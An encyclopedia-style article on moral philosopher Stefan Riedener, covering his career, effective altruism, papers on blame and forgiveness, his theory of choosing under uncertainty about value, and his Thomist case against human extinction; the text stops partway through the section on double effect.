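# Stefan Riedener: career and work in moral philosophy

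## Education, posts and published work

Stefan Riedener is a moral philosopher at the University of Bergen in Norway. He works mainly on how to choose when you are unsure what is valuable, how bad human extinction would be if judged by the views of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, and whether we may care less about people in the far future than about people alive now. He has also regularly published papers on everyday moral practices such as promising, blaming and forgiving.

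### Zurich, Oxford, Bergen

Riedener took his BA in Zurich, and besides philosophy he studied mathematics and literature. In an interview for the University of Bergen's article *Stefan Riedener wins Young Researcher's Prize 2024*, he presents philosophy as a way of having both. He says that mathematics deals with necessary facts that give no guidance on how to live, while literature deals with living but leaves its truths unstated. Philosophy, in his account, brings mathematical rigour to the problems of living that literature deals with. The earliest item under his name at PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, is a 2010 preprint on the theory of knowledge rather than ethics, a critique of the philosopher Jason Stanley.

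He went on to a master's degree and a doctorate (DPhil) at St John's College, Oxford, and submitted his thesis, *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, in February 2015. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes or options are morally better than others. You are axiologically uncertain if you don't know which of these theories is true, for instance because you can't settle how much an animal's pain counts compared with a person's. Very roughly, Riedener proposes weighting each theory's valuation by the probability that the theory is true.

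William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, introduced Riedener to the topic of his thesis, as Riedener recounts in *Uncertain Values* (2021), the book that grew out of it. John Broome supervised the thesis, and Hilary Greaves did so toward the end. Christian List and Frank Arntzenius examined it. The Clarendon Fund and the Swiss Study Foundation paid for much of the work. Parts of the book had already appeared as articles in *Utilitas* in 2019 and *Philosophical Studies* in 2020.

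After Oxford he returned to Zurich. Philosophie.ch's *Stefan Riedener*, an undated profile on a Swiss philosophy portal, describes him as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Zurich's ethics centre. Oxford Talks' *Dr Stefan Riedener*, a listing for a lecture on 1 June 2018, is the earliest dated source that gives Zurich as his university. Vontobel's *Gegensätze* (2019), an issue of a Swiss wealth manager's magazine, places him at the university's chair of applied ethics. He left in 2023, after at least five years there. None of these sources gives a starting date, so the three years or so after his thesis are unaccounted for.

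He also spent time at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied how someone with limited resources could do the most good. In the acknowledgments of the 2021 book, he writes that the institute "hosted" him while he was working on the material. That is the usual word for a visit, and there is no evidence that he was ever on the staff. No dates are given for his stay or stays, but they must fall between the institute's founding and the book's publication. The institute's annual report for 2018–19 puts its formal establishment in early 2018, although IAI TV's *Hilary Greaves* lists Greaves, his former supervisor, as founding director from 2017. The institute had ten senior academic visitors in 2018–19, but the report doesn't name them. One dated sign of a connection is the June 2018 lecture on effective altruism and on comparing values across moral theories, which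 Greaves helped organise. The institute closed at the end of July 2025.

The University of Bergen's philosophy department announced in its newsletter *Semesternytt våren 2023* (2023) that it had hired Riedener as *førsteamanuensis* (associate professor) in practical philosophy, starting in the autumn semester of 2023. His first project there was to be a general theory of partiality, an account of when and why we may favour some people over others. In 2024 he won the Young Researcher's Prize. The university still gave his rank as associate professor then, and this is the latest title on record, since the department's staff list names him without a title.

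### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is a project and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Riedener told the University of Bergen in 2024 that it seemed a small, student-run affair when he arrived in Oxford, and that it soon spread across the world. He was drawn to it during his master's degree and took part while he was in Oxford, though he doesn't say in what role.

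Riedener remained committed after Oxford. By 2019 he had signed the pledge of Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members promise a share of their income to effective charities, and was donating ten percent of his. In the Vontobel interview he speaks for effective altruism, opposite Georg von Schnurbein, who directs a centre for philanthropy studies in Basel and calls the movement dangerous. Von Schnurbein argues that it relies on theory and statistics that don't carry over into practice, and that it reduces the people it helps to a number.

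Riedener's defence already had limits. He said that acting on effectiveness alone would be wrong because it would amount to utilitarianism, which effective altruism doesn't by definition include. He held that it is wrong to kill an innocent person even to save two others, and wrong to force help on someone who doesn't want it. He also thought that closeness can give you a reason to rescue someone you are close to rather than a stranger, even when rescuing the stranger would be more effective. But if the resources that would help one person in your circle could save a hundred lives in developing countries, he thought effectiveness "surely" matters more. On the whole, he thought people should give effectiveness more weight than they do.

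He also took up the movement's growing interest in the distant future. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Riedener (2022), in *Human extinction from a Thomist perspective*, gives nuclear wars, pandemics and supervolcano eruptions as examples, and in 2019 he had listed the development of artificial intelligence as a possible cause of extinction. He told Vontobel that extinction would be an astronomically large loss, so even slightly reducing the risk does a great deal of good. In another interview from his Zurich years, Gull and Nickl's *Doing Good Effectively*, he says that investing in humanity's long-term future is one highly effective way of doing good.

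The wider idea behind this is longtermism, the view that what matters most today is setting a good course for the very long-term future. Strong longtermism goes further and holds that what we ought to do depends almost entirely on effects in the very distant future. In his later writing on the subject, Riedener calls this stronger view simply "longtermism".

Riedener edited *Effective Altruism and Religion* with two colleagues, Markus Huppenbauer of the University of Zurich and Dominic Roser, who teaches at the University of Fribourg and whose work includes climate justice. Riedener and Roser wrote the introduction. The book came out in 2022, after Huppenbauer's death, and includes his reflections on the ethics and culture of donating money.

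By 2024 Riedener had distanced himself from effective altruism. He told the University of Bergen that he had grown more and more uneasy about it and now thinks it takes the wrong point of view. Its adherents try to "look at the world from outside" and ask how to do the most good overall. He objects that human beings always stand somewhere in particular, with different relationships to different people, places and things, and that these relationships matter to how we ought to live.

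Riedener had already said in 2019 that personal relationships matter, but he then treated them as one consideration that could sometimes outweigh effectiveness, and only up to a point. In 2024 they are his reason for thinking that the question "how can I do the most good overall?" is a bad place to begin. He doesn't say when his view shifted, and little can be concluded from a short interview about a prize in which he describes himself in retrospect. He continued to work on these questions. In 2025 he introduced a journal symposium on longtermism, and he published a chapter arguing that we have reasons to care less about far-future people.

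### Promises, blame and forgiveness

The department in Bergen introduced him as a researcher on uncertainty about moral theories, the philosophy of effective altruism, and the moral emotions, especially those involved in holding one another responsible. A large part of his articles is about the moral emotions, the least known of the three areas outside philosophy.

*The Point of Promises* appeared in the journal *Ethics* in 2022. Riedener wrote it with Philipp Schwind, who according to the University of Zurich worked at its Center for Ethics from February 2015 to January 2022. They explain why some promises bind more strongly than others, what exactly promises cover, and what you still owe after breaking one. Their explanation relies on what they call the point of a promise, which is a reason to do the promised thing for the other person's sake that exists independently of the promise. Suppose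 a friend needs a lift to hospital. You already have a reason to drive her, and when you promise to, that reason becomes a duty. It's no surprise if this duty is weightier than the duty to bring her a newspaper you promised her. Promises to do something that is of no use to anyone look like the hard case for this view, because there seems to be no prior reason for the promise to turn into a duty.

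His paper on gratitude, published online in *Inquiry* in 2020 and in a printed volume in 2023, rejects the assumption, which he thinks nobody had questioned, that gratitude is always a response to a benefit or an attempted benefit. He argues that you may fittingly be grateful to someone for treating you justly, for not using you as a mere instrument, or even for holding back from benefiting you. In such cases, he argues, you are responding to the other person's moral regard for you, which does not always reduce to a benefit.

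Several of Riedener's papers are about blame. *The Standing To Blame* (2019) starts from the common view that people lose the right to criticise others over norms they don't take seriously themselves. If Adam is aggressive and unrepentant about it, he is in no position to blame Celia for being aggressive. Other philosophers had explained this by moral principles, such as that hypocrisy is wrong or that hypocrites forfeit a right. Riedener's subtitle, *Why Moral Disapproval Is What It Is*, suggests that he instead explains it by the nature of disapproval.

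Riedener's 2020 paper, *Don't make a fetish of faults: a vindication of moral luck*, compares three drivers. Alice would drive recklessly if she could, Belen drives recklessly but hurts nobody, and Cleo drives recklessly and kills a child. In practice we blame them very unequally, but sceptics about moral luck argue that nobody is responsible for what lies beyond their control, and only luck separates the three. Riedener calls his position "somewhat reconciliatory", but by titling the paper a vindication of moral luck, he sides more with ordinary practice.

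His account of forgiveness offers one way to reconcile the two sides. On the standard view, you forgive by overcoming your resentment, which raises the question of when it is fitting to stop resenting someone who is as guilty as ever. In *Forgiveness and the Significance of Wrongs* (2022) he answers that resentment responds to the wrongdoer's blameworthiness being significant *for you*, or worth your caring about, and not just to the blameworthiness itself. Someone can be blameworthy without their blameworthiness being significant for you, so resentment could stop being fitting even though the wrongdoer is no less guilty. The same distinction would let someone hold that the drivers Belen and Cleo are equally at fault, but that the dead child's parents have far more reason to care about Cleo's fault than about Belen's.

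Riedener's 2023 German article, *Verzeihen als normative Fähigkeit*, treats forgiveness as a normative power, roughly an ability to change what people may claim from one another, as consent and promises do. He holds that to forgive is to give up your claim to treat the wrongdoer as responsible for the wrong. He defends this view against proposals by Susanne Boshammer and Christopher Bennett, arguing mainly that it better explains how forgiving gives someone a second chance. The view need not conflict with the theory about resentment, because Riedener is asking how best to understand forgiveness *if* we think of it as a power, and a person can both give up a claim and get over a feeling.

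Riedener's chapter *Standing Above a Wrong* is about not letting a wrong bother you. It is for *Moral Psychology of Resentment*, a Bloomsbury volume that Max Lewis and Antti Kauppinen are editing. On his proposal, people who stand above a wrong may care about it in other ways, but not as a reason to blame anyone. You may still think that the wrongdoer is culpable and that you would be entitled to blame them. He asks when, if ever, we should take this attitude.

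### Work with Adam Lovett

His most frequent co-author is Adam Lovett, a philosopher at the Australian Catholic University. The University of Bergen lists five articles by the pair. The first, *On Keeping Things in Proportion* (2019), is about importance, by which they mean how much it is fitting to care about a thing. They explore a view they call Proportionalism, on which a thing's importance depends on its share of all the value in the world. On this view, if more valuable things are added to the world, it becomes fitting to care less about each of the old ones, even though none of them has become less valuable.

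In *Group Agents and Moral Status* (2021), Lovett and Riedener hold that organisations have what they call a fragmented moral status, with some of the claims that people have but not others. For example, we can owe it to an organisation to keep a promise we made to it, and can owe it gratitude, in their view. But nobody thinks that Goldman Sachs should have a vote, or that breaking up Standard Oil was anything like a killing. Lovett and Riedener look for an explanation of this pattern.

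Since 2024 the two have published three papers on contact with value, applying the idea to welfare, commonsense duties and, in *Touching the Good* (2025), special relationships. The symposium introduction, in *Moral Philosophy and Politics*, and the chapter on far-future people also appeared in 2025. PhilPeople lists the chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press volume edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad.

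PhilPeople lists *Standing Above a Wrong* and *The Manifestation Account of Responsibility* as forthcoming, the latter in the journal *Ergo*. The *Ergo* paper concerns theories on which we are responsible for whatever expresses who we are as persons. Existing versions cover only actions and states of mind, but we also hold people responsible for outcomes in the world, such as someone's death or survival. The paper aims to revise the theory to account for these too.

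## How to choose when unsure what is valuable

From his doctoral thesis to *Uncertain Values*, Riedener asks how to rank your options when you don't know which axiology is true. In the book, he introduces the question with the example of Raphael, who has a single pill that can relieve either Martha's mild headache or the much greater pain of a donkey, Baldwin. Raphael knows what the pill does, but he's unsure whether a donkey's pain counts as much as a person's. It's better to help Martha on a speciesist axiology and Baldwin on a non-speciesist one.

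Riedener stipulates that the speciesist view is true, so in one sense it's better to help Martha. But Raphael doesn't know that. If he were instead unsure whether his pill was a painkiller or a lethal poison, and it was in fact a painkiller, giving it to Martha would turn out well, but he'd be risking her life to treat a headache. We can judge that act by its outcome or by the risk he took, and Riedener thinks we can do the same when the uncertainty is about value. He uses "value" for how good an option is when we take into account uncertainty about ordinary facts but not about axiologies. He uses "m-value", short for meta-value, for how good it is when we take both into account. Helping Martha is better, but it's still open which option is m-better.

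Some philosophers doubt that we should care about m-value. Brian Weatherson argues that it would be perverse to turn down a steak merely because eating meat might be wrong, since you'd be acting out of concern for morality in the abstract and not for animals. Riedener replies that an ideal person might not need such a motive, but that his question is for people who aren't ideal. He finds it implausible that we should risk doing something terrible just to avoid an unattractive motive. Elizabeth Harman argues that a Mafia member who kills innocent people because he sincerely believes he must is still blameworthy, so moral uncertainty can't affect what you subjectively ought to do. Riedener thinks this is too harsh, because the society we grow up in shapes which moral truths we can see. He adds that an uncertain person should in any case be trying to do good, not to escape blame.

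### Expected value and the missing scale

His answer is Expected Value Maximisation (EVM). One option is m-better than another exactly when it has the greater expected value across axiologies:

expected value of x = p₁G₁(x) + p₂G₂(x) + … + pₙGₙ(x)

Here p₁ is the probability that the first axiology is true, G₁(x) is the value of option x on that axiology, and so on. The numbers in the following table are illustrative. Raphael gives the speciesist view a probability of 0.7 and the other view 0.3.

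| Option | Speciesist view (0.7) | Non-speciesist view (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Martha | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Help the donkey | 1 | 10 | 3.7 |
| Help Martha, second view halved | 3 | 1.5 | 2.55 |
| Help the donkey, second view halved | 1 | 5 | 2.2 |

With the first set of numbers Raphael should help the donkey, and with the second he should help Martha. Halving the numbers leaves the donkey's relief worth more than three times Martha's on the non-speciesist view, but it changes how much a unit of value on that view counts relative to a unit on the other. So EVM needs intertheoretic comparisons, which put the two views on a common scale.

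Many philosophers doubt that there is a common scale for comparing value across moral theories. Edward Gracely calls such comparisons "essentially meaningless". James Hudson imagines someone torn between the view that only pleasure is valuable and the view that only self-realisation is. She is certain that one of the two is worthless, so Hudson concludes that she can have no common measure for them. John Broome considers total utilitarianism, which counts total wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which counts wellbeing per person. He says that averaging across them would be like averaging a distance and a speed.

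One response that needs no scale is My Favourite Theory, on which you follow whichever axiology you find most probable, so Raphael helps Martha. Gracely endorsed this view, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended a revised version.

### The theorem

In decision theory, one can prove that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there are numbers whose expectation the person in effect maximises. Riedener applies this method to the facts about which options are m-better than others.

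Riedener ranks prospects, which are lotteries over pairs of an axiology and an outcome. For example, one prospect gives a one-in-four chance that the non-speciesist view is true and a donkey suffers. Some prospects are bizarre, such as pressing a button that helps an animal if one axiology is true and a person if another is. Riedener imagines that a demon who knows the true axiology built the button. He thinks there can be facts about m-value even in such cases, and the theorem requires a ranking of all prospects.

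The theorem has two sets of conditions. The first set is the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which must hold for each axiology's ranking and for the m-value ranking too:

- **Completeness:** of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a lottery between A and C is better than the same lottery with B in A's place.
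- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B, and some other lottery between A and C is worse than B.

The other requirement is the Pareto condition, which links the rankings. It applies to any two prospects in which the axiologies have the same probabilities. If the prospects are equally good on every axiology with nonzero probability, they're equally m-good. If one is at least as good on all of these axiologies and better on at least one, it's m-better.

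When all this holds, there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome under each axiology. Ranking prospects by their expected u yields the m-value ranking, and the numbers for any single axiology yield that axiology's own ranking. You can choose any zero and unit for u, but they must be the same for all the axiologies. Halving the numbers for the non-speciesist view alone, for example, would change the m-value ranking.

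Riedener adds a stipulation to this mathematical result, which he calls the prospect-explication. It defines differences in value as the differences between these numbers. Relieving Martha matters equally on both of Raphael's views if, when the views are equally probable, relieving her only if the first is true is exactly as m-good as relieving her only if the second is true. The numbers in the top half of the table meet this condition. With the halved numbers, the two options would be equally m-good only if the non-speciesist view were twice as probable as the other. The economist John Harsanyi had argued for utilitarianism in a similar way in 1955, with people in the place of axiologies.

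*An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (Riedener 2020), an article version of the argument, uses the theorem to explain what comparisons across axiologies mean and to argue systematically that EVM is true. The argument excludes rival views. Suppose two options are equally good on your favourite theory, which has a probability of 0.6, but one is better on the only alternative. My Favourite Theory makes them equally m-good, which violates the Pareto condition. You could let the other theory break ties, but the theorem implies that the repaired view must violate one of the four axioms. Gustafsson and Torpman's version of My Favourite Theory faces this difficulty. In his December 2024 review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Gustafsson describes its main goal as an axiomatic argument for EVM, which takes the form of a representation theorem.

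Another rival is caution. Suppose two axiologies are equally probable. One outcome is worth 0 on the first and 31 on the second, and another is worth 30 and 0. A cautious person might take the square root of the expected value on each axiology before averaging, which gives low values more weight. The first outcome then scores about 2.8 and the second slightly less, but a coin toss between them scores 3.9. This ranking violates Independence, which implies that replacing half the chance of the better outcome with a chance of the worse one shouldn't improve the prospect. Someone who finds hedging attractive may think this counts against Independence, and Riedener grants that one can argue from the appeal of hedging against Independence as well as from Independence against hedging.

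Riedener is more confident about the Pareto condition. Its counterpart for people is controversial because it can conflict with equality. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve point out that a lottery giving one person 31 and another 10 may be a better gamble for each of them than 20 for sure, even though it's certain to leave them unequal. Riedener sees no similar reason to want an option to do equally well on different axiologies. This seems a good reply, since only people can have a complaint about inequality. The kind of caution that would violate the condition also has the odd result that an option can be m-better even when you're certain it's worse.

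### Axiologies that break the axioms

Riedener doesn't claim that every axiology satisfies the four axioms. Completeness is the hardest to defend. For example, a successful musician's life may seem neither better nor worse than a successful lawyer's. If the two were exactly equal, a slight improvement to the musician's life, such as one more successful serenade instead of an evening with a migraine, would make it better than the lawyer's, but it doesn't seem to. Continuity fails if any gain in wellbeing outranks any amount of beauty, or if very small probabilities count for nothing. Some risk-averse axiologies violate Independence.

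Some of these failures disappear when we describe outcomes in more detail. If it matters whether a person had a fair chance, losing after a fair lottery and losing without one are different outcomes, and Independence may survive. Riedener thinks axiologies that still violate Independence or Continuity are comparatively rare and implausible, at least in a finite world. The method doesn't help with Completeness. It also has problems with deontological theories, on which some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and Riedener has doubts about extending his argument from axiology to morality as a whole.

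But he also holds that we should give some of the offending axiologies at least a little credence. The theorem applies only when all the axiologies you take seriously satisfy the axioms, so on his own account it doesn't cover everything a reasonable person is unsure about, and "rare and implausible" understates this limit. Riedener himself argues that if you were certain of an axiology that breaks the axioms, your judgments of m-value should presumably follow it and break them too. He concludes that the axioms can't be general rules for choosing under uncertainty: "Their mere doubtfulness implies their strict falsity."

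If you're also unsure whether EVM is the right theory of m-value, you can't simply run the argument again with theories of m-value in place of axiologies, because any rival to EVM that respects the Pareto condition breaks one of the axioms. The theorem supports EVM for a restricted range of axiologies, which Riedener calls "interestingly large".

### Reading off probabilities

The basic theorem takes the probabilities of axiologies for granted. Riedener doesn't think we're entitled to do this, because it isn't clear what it means to give speciesism a probability of 0.05 rather than 0.1. We also risk confusing probability with value. An axiology may weigh heavily in your judgments because you find it likely, or because you find it unlikely but think much would be at stake if it were true.

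Riedener separates how values compare from how probable you think each axiology is by asking for two kinds of judgment. First you judge prospects with stipulated probabilities, for example by imagining that God picked the true axiology with a quantum device whose chances you know. These judgments reveal how values compare. Then you judge prospects in light of your actual uncertainty. Since the values are already fixed, these judgments reveal your probabilities. A further axiom requires the two sets of judgments to be consistent.

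Riedener considers someone thinking of going vegan who is sure that only welfare matters. She estimates that going vegan would raise animal welfare by some amount and lower human welfare by 60 percent of that amount. She is unsure between an axiology that counts animal welfare fully and one that counts it half as much as human welfare. She judges that, if the two were equally likely, it would be equally m-bad for a woman called Maria to be killed if the first is true or if the second is, so a human death is equally bad on both. She also judges that, given her actual uncertainty, two deaths if the first is true are as m-bad as one death if the second is. So she must give the first a probability of one third and the second two thirds. The expected value of going vegan is then ⅓ × (1 − 0.6) + ⅔ × (0.5 − 0.6) = 1/15, which is above zero, so going vegan is m-better even though she thinks it's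 probably worse.

Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg have objected to defining probabilities in this way in ordinary decision theory. Hardly anyone satisfies the axioms, and anyone who does maximises expected value automatically, so telling people to maximise it seems empty. Riedener answers that the instruction is to satisfy the axioms, and people can fail to do that. He accepts that this makes the subjective version of EVM a test of whether your judgments cohere. An objective version would also require you to have the probabilities that your evidence supports.

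### Is the argument circular?

Riedener may have assumed what he set out to prove. Raphael wants to know whom it's m-better to help. To apply EVM, he must compare values across the two views, but that comparison itself consists in facts about what is m-better. Andrew Sepielli objected in 2009 that this kind of definition simply assumes we should maximise expected value.

Riedener replies that his definition assumes much less. By itself, it excludes only views on which an axiology constantly gets more or less weight than its probability warrants. To exclude My Favourite Theory or caution, he needs the Pareto condition and the axioms, which he has to defend separately. That seems right, since you could accept his definition of comparisons and still reject EVM by rejecting Independence.

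A related objection is that he gets the explanation backwards. According to this objection, it's m-better to help Baldwin *because* so much is at stake for him on the non-speciesist view, not the other way round. Riedener says he isn't explaining either fact by the other, since he takes them to be the same fact. Something else may still explain why it holds.

Even if the charge of circularity fails, EVM can't justify the judgment about Maria, because the scale is derived from judgments like that one. It can extend the verdict from simple cases to harder ones, such as going vegan. If the would-be vegan finds the result absurd, she has to give up one of her judgments, and EVM doesn't determine which. Something other than EVM has to make some comparisons more reasonable than others.

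### What makes a comparison correct

Riedener first argues that some comparisons between views must hold. Suppose you're 99 percent sure that all welfare matters and 1 percent sure that only human welfare does. In one prospect, a million mammals live long and happy lives while one person suffers a hangnail. In the other, the mammals live in agony and the person has no hangnail. If the two views weren't comparable at all, neither prospect would be m-better, which is very hard to believe.

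Riedener finds the existing accounts of such comparisons unsatisfactory. If the comparisons were up to each person, someone with a very small credence that he is a Nietzschean superman could judge it m-best to do whatever he pleased, and nobody could fault him. William MacAskill has suggested a formula that equalises how widely values vary on each theory, but more seems to be at stake if both beauty and pleasure matter than if only pleasure does. Christian Tarsney appeals to facts about how valuable pleasure would be if beauty were valuable too, which at best works only for theories that overlap. Jacob Ross appeals to how strongly we ought to feel about things. Riedener objects that if two people care about everything in the same proportions but one cares more intensely, they differ in temperament, not in their views about what is valuable.

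His own account, published in 2019 as *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons* and partly reused in the book, begins with rules for reasonable belief. A comparison is correct if ideally reasonable deliberation by these rules would lead you to it. His three candidate rules are Simplicity, which favours simpler sets of beliefs; Conservatism, which favours changing your beliefs as little as new evidence allows; and Coherence, which favours beliefs that support one another. If you've long thought that only pleasure is valuable and now begin to suspect that beauty is too, the simplest and least disruptive assumption is that pleasure is worth the same whether or not beauty is valuable. If you also think that you'd merely been blind to beauty, Coherence supports the same assumption, since nothing suggests that you were wrong about pleasure.

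The rules can conflict, and Riedener gives no formula for balancing them. They also make the correct comparison depend partly on what you believed before, so it can differ between two people who are undecided between the same axiologies. He accepts this, reasoning that theories of rational belief generally leave some room for different starting points.

Constructivism is most convincing when one theory adds a new value to another. Raphael's case is harder because both of his views value both kinds of relief, but in different proportions. The top half of the table keeps Martha's relief at 3 on both views. If the donkey's relief is kept at 10 on both views instead, Martha's is worth 30 on the speciesist view, and helping her has the higher expected value, 21.9 against 10. The vegan case is just as sensitive to which value is held fixed. Riedener holds the value of human welfare fixed, but if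 the value of animal welfare is held fixed instead, the expected value of going vegan is exactly zero.

Simplicity doesn't seem to favour either choice. Conservatism might favour one, if Raphael has always trusted his sense of how bad human pain is and has only recently begun to think about donkeys. Someone who began with firmer views about animals could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

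Constructivism is also the clearest change since the doctoral thesis, where Riedener organised the chapter on comparisons around two other positions, comparativism and absolutism. He had already argued in the thesis that comparisons are generally possible but sometimes imprecise, and had included an account of probabilities and a theorem for axiologies that aren't fully comparable. He later renamed the thesis's "u-value" (2015, for "uncertainty-relative value") to "m-value".

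### Rough comparisons

Constructivism gives Riedener another reason to drop Completeness. If one view holds that only pleasure matters and another values keeping promises, it would seem arbitrary to say exactly how many hangnails are as bad on the first view as a broken promise is on the second. In the last chapter of the book he therefore proves a version of the theorem without Completeness. Instead of one function u there may be a set of them, and one option is m-better than another only if it has the greater expected value on every function in the set.

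Suppose Raphael can conclude from reasonable deliberation only that the non-speciesist numbers should be somewhere between half their original size and their full original size. He should help the donkey if they are above two thirds of that size, and Martha if they are below it. Since his range includes both possibilities, neither option is m-better, and EVM doesn't determine what he should do with the pill.

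## Human extinction judged by Aquinas's ethics

Scholars met at the University of Fribourg in late summer 2019 to discuss effective altruism from religious points of view. Nine of the ten chapters in *Effective Altruism and Religion*, including Riedener's on human extinction, began as talks there. As Roser and colleagues explain in the introduction, the movement is very secular, and in one survey 86 percent of its members called themselves non-religious, agnostic or atheist. But religious people have long done much of the world's charitable work, and the editors knew of only a handful of academic articles on how effective altruism and religion relate. They wanted to start a discussion of what believers could learn from the movement or should reject in it, and what the movement could learn from religion.

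The contributors disagree a good deal. Calvin Baker argues that on a classical Indian Buddhist view, safeguarding humanity's long-term future is futile because unenlightened beings are reborn into lives dominated by suffering. Riedener argues that Christians should agree with effective altruists that preventing human extinction is extremely important, but for different reasons.

Riedener first set out the argument in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, a Global Priorities Institute working paper from January 2021. The book's imprint and the University of Zurich's repository date the published chapter to 2022, but PhilPapers gives 2021, the year of the working paper.

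### The utilitarian case

Riedener begins with the case that utilitarians make. Suppose humanity survives for another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time, each living a very good life of 100 years. That makes 10¹⁷ future lives. Now suppose we raise the chance of this future, as against extinction this century, by one millionth of a percentage point:

10¹⁷ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁹ lives

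In expectation, this is as good as saving a billion lives for certain. Riedener points out that non-utilitarians can find this compelling too, since something similar follows on any view that gives weight to impartial expected welfare.

*High risk, low reward*, a paper for *Philosophy and Public Affairs* that cites Riedener in passing, challenges this kind of reasoning. If the risk stays high in every later century, surviving this one doesn't secure a billion years. In the paper's simplest model, every century has the same value and risk. With 10 billion lives per century and a 20 percent risk in each, cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁰ ÷ 0.2, or 500 lives. The figure becomes astronomical again if the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, but the paper finds little support for that assumption. This is a smaller problem for Riedener than for a utilitarian,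 because most of his argument doesn't depend on how many people would live.

The estimates of extinction risk he cites are now of historical interest. In 2006 the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 9.5 percent chance of extinction within a century. In an informal poll in 2008, risk experts put the chance at 19 percent by 2100. A 2015 report by the Global Challenges Foundation gave 5 to 10 percent for climate change, nuclear war and artificial intelligence together. As Riedener says in a footnote, the last figure covers events that *could* set off a collapse and eventually extinction, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of extinction itself.

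He considers only "non-transitionary anthropogenic extinction", in which humanity dies out through its own actions and no non-human intelligence takes its place. He also treats extinction as something humanity does collectively, and asks what we ought to do about it together rather than individually.

### Three reasons from Aquinas

Riedener's first reason comes from natural law. Aquinas holds that God governs the universe by a plan, which we can't know directly but can partly infer from the inclinations God has given us. In the *Summa Theologica* he lists three kinds. We share with all things the inclination to preserve ourselves, and with other animals the inclination to have and raise offspring. As rational beings, we're also inclined to know the truth about God. Aquinas allows celibacy, but he says the duty to procreate falls on "the multitude", so we'd fail in it as a species if we drove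 ourselves extinct. We'd also fail in every other part of our natural end, since we have to exist to achieve any of it, and we'd have no second chance.

One could reply that natural law doesn't require anyone to live as long as possible, and that prolonging a life past its natural end can even be wrong. In the published chapter, Riedener answers that species don't age and don't seem to have a natural endpoint.

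The second reason is pride, or *superbia*, which Aquinas calls the most grievous of sins. The proud person reaches for powers that God hasn't assigned to us, including the power to decide over life and death. Riedener finds two kinds of pride in human-caused extinction. We'd probably die through technologies such as nuclear weapons, biotechnology or AI, having overestimated our ability to control them. We'd also have made a life-and-death decision by preventing perhaps quadrillions of lives.

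The third reason is the value of humanity. Aquinas holds that humans are the only bodily creatures who can know God, which makes them God's image and the most valuable part of the physical world. He also thinks that the perfection of the universe depends on its containing different kinds of goodness, and human extinction would remove one of those kinds entirely. A standard utilitarian, by contrast, sees only a difference in degree between a world of flourishing societies and a world with one lizard enjoying the sun.

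You can accept any of these reasons without the others. Riedener also thinks that Christians can accept them without Aquinas's harsher conclusions, such as that sex known to be infertile is always wrong, that the state may execute criminals, or that we may use animals merely as means. The argument from pride is harder to separate from such conclusions. If preventing people from existing usurps God's authority, contraception seems to do so too. Riedener suggests that contraception might be permissible if the intention is good, or that the commandment to love ourselves and our partners might authorise it. But once he makes such exceptions, it's no longer clear that preventing lives usurps God's authority at all. The charge that we overrated our control over our own technology is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on the number of lives.

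### Would God let it happen?

Riedener sees no reason why trust in God should make Christians less careful than others about preventing human extinction. For Aquinas, God is all-knowing and all-powerful and loves everything that exists, so a believer might conclude that God won't let us die out, or that if he does, it will be for the best. Riedener compares extinction with road accidents. Trust in God may console a Christian after a crash, but Christians should still stop at red lights and check their brakes as carefully as everyone else. After the flood, God promises that water will never again destroy all life. But in the Book of Revelation, the nations gather for war just before the earth disappears, and if all the misery we know of is compatible with providence, extinction may be too.

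His co-editor Dominic Roser is less sure that Christians should try to control everything they can. In his chapter, Roser points out that God told Gideon to go to war with 300 men when 32,000 were available. He suggests that how long humanity lasts may be for God to decide, though he calls the thought speculative. Riedener objects that this position is unstable. God's existence either leaves the need for caution unchanged or removes it entirely, and it's hard to see why it would justify being only somewhat less careful.

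This seems hasty. Roser could say that we should leave some matters wholly to God and others not at all, rather than be a little careless about everything. But his suggestion doesn't justify ignoring the risk of extinction. If only God may decide how long humanity lasts, we overstep our authority by ending it ourselves, which is Riedener's argument from pride.

Riedener doesn't discuss a more specific objection, which came up in an online debate about *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk* (2022). The author, a Catholic priest and doctoral student at Durham University, argues that Christians can't presume that Christ would return just in time to prevent our self-destruction. He adds that Aquinas considered a universe without humans impossible. If so, Riedener is applying Aquinas's ethics to a case that Aquinas didn't think could arise. A commenter who had left the Catholic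 faith replied that the creeds say Christ will judge "the living and the dead", so some people must still be alive when he returns. The priest answered that people of deep faith still look both ways before crossing the street. The commenter rejected the comparison because scripture says that individuals can be lost but implies that humanity will survive until Christ returns.

For a Christian who takes the creeds literally, this is a stronger objection than the promise after the flood. Riedener's best answer may be a biblical passage that he added to the published chapter at Roser's suggestion. Mordecai tells Esther that the Jews will be saved in any case, yet still expects her to try to save them. So even if our survival is guaranteed, it might come about through human care. But then the reason for taking care can't be that we might otherwise die out.

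The blog post *Christians and effective altruism* raises a related doubt about the value of humanity. It says that for Christians, the end of humanity as we know it is the beginning of a world of infinite goodness, rather than the destruction of all value. Riedener acknowledges the belief that humans will always live on in some form, but leaves its implications for another occasion.

### Extinction as a side effect

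Aquinas introduced the doctrine of double effect, under which you may sometimes cause a harm you foresee but may never intend it. For example, you may kill an attacker if your aim is to save your own life. Since hardly anyone intends human extinction, we may seem blameless for it.

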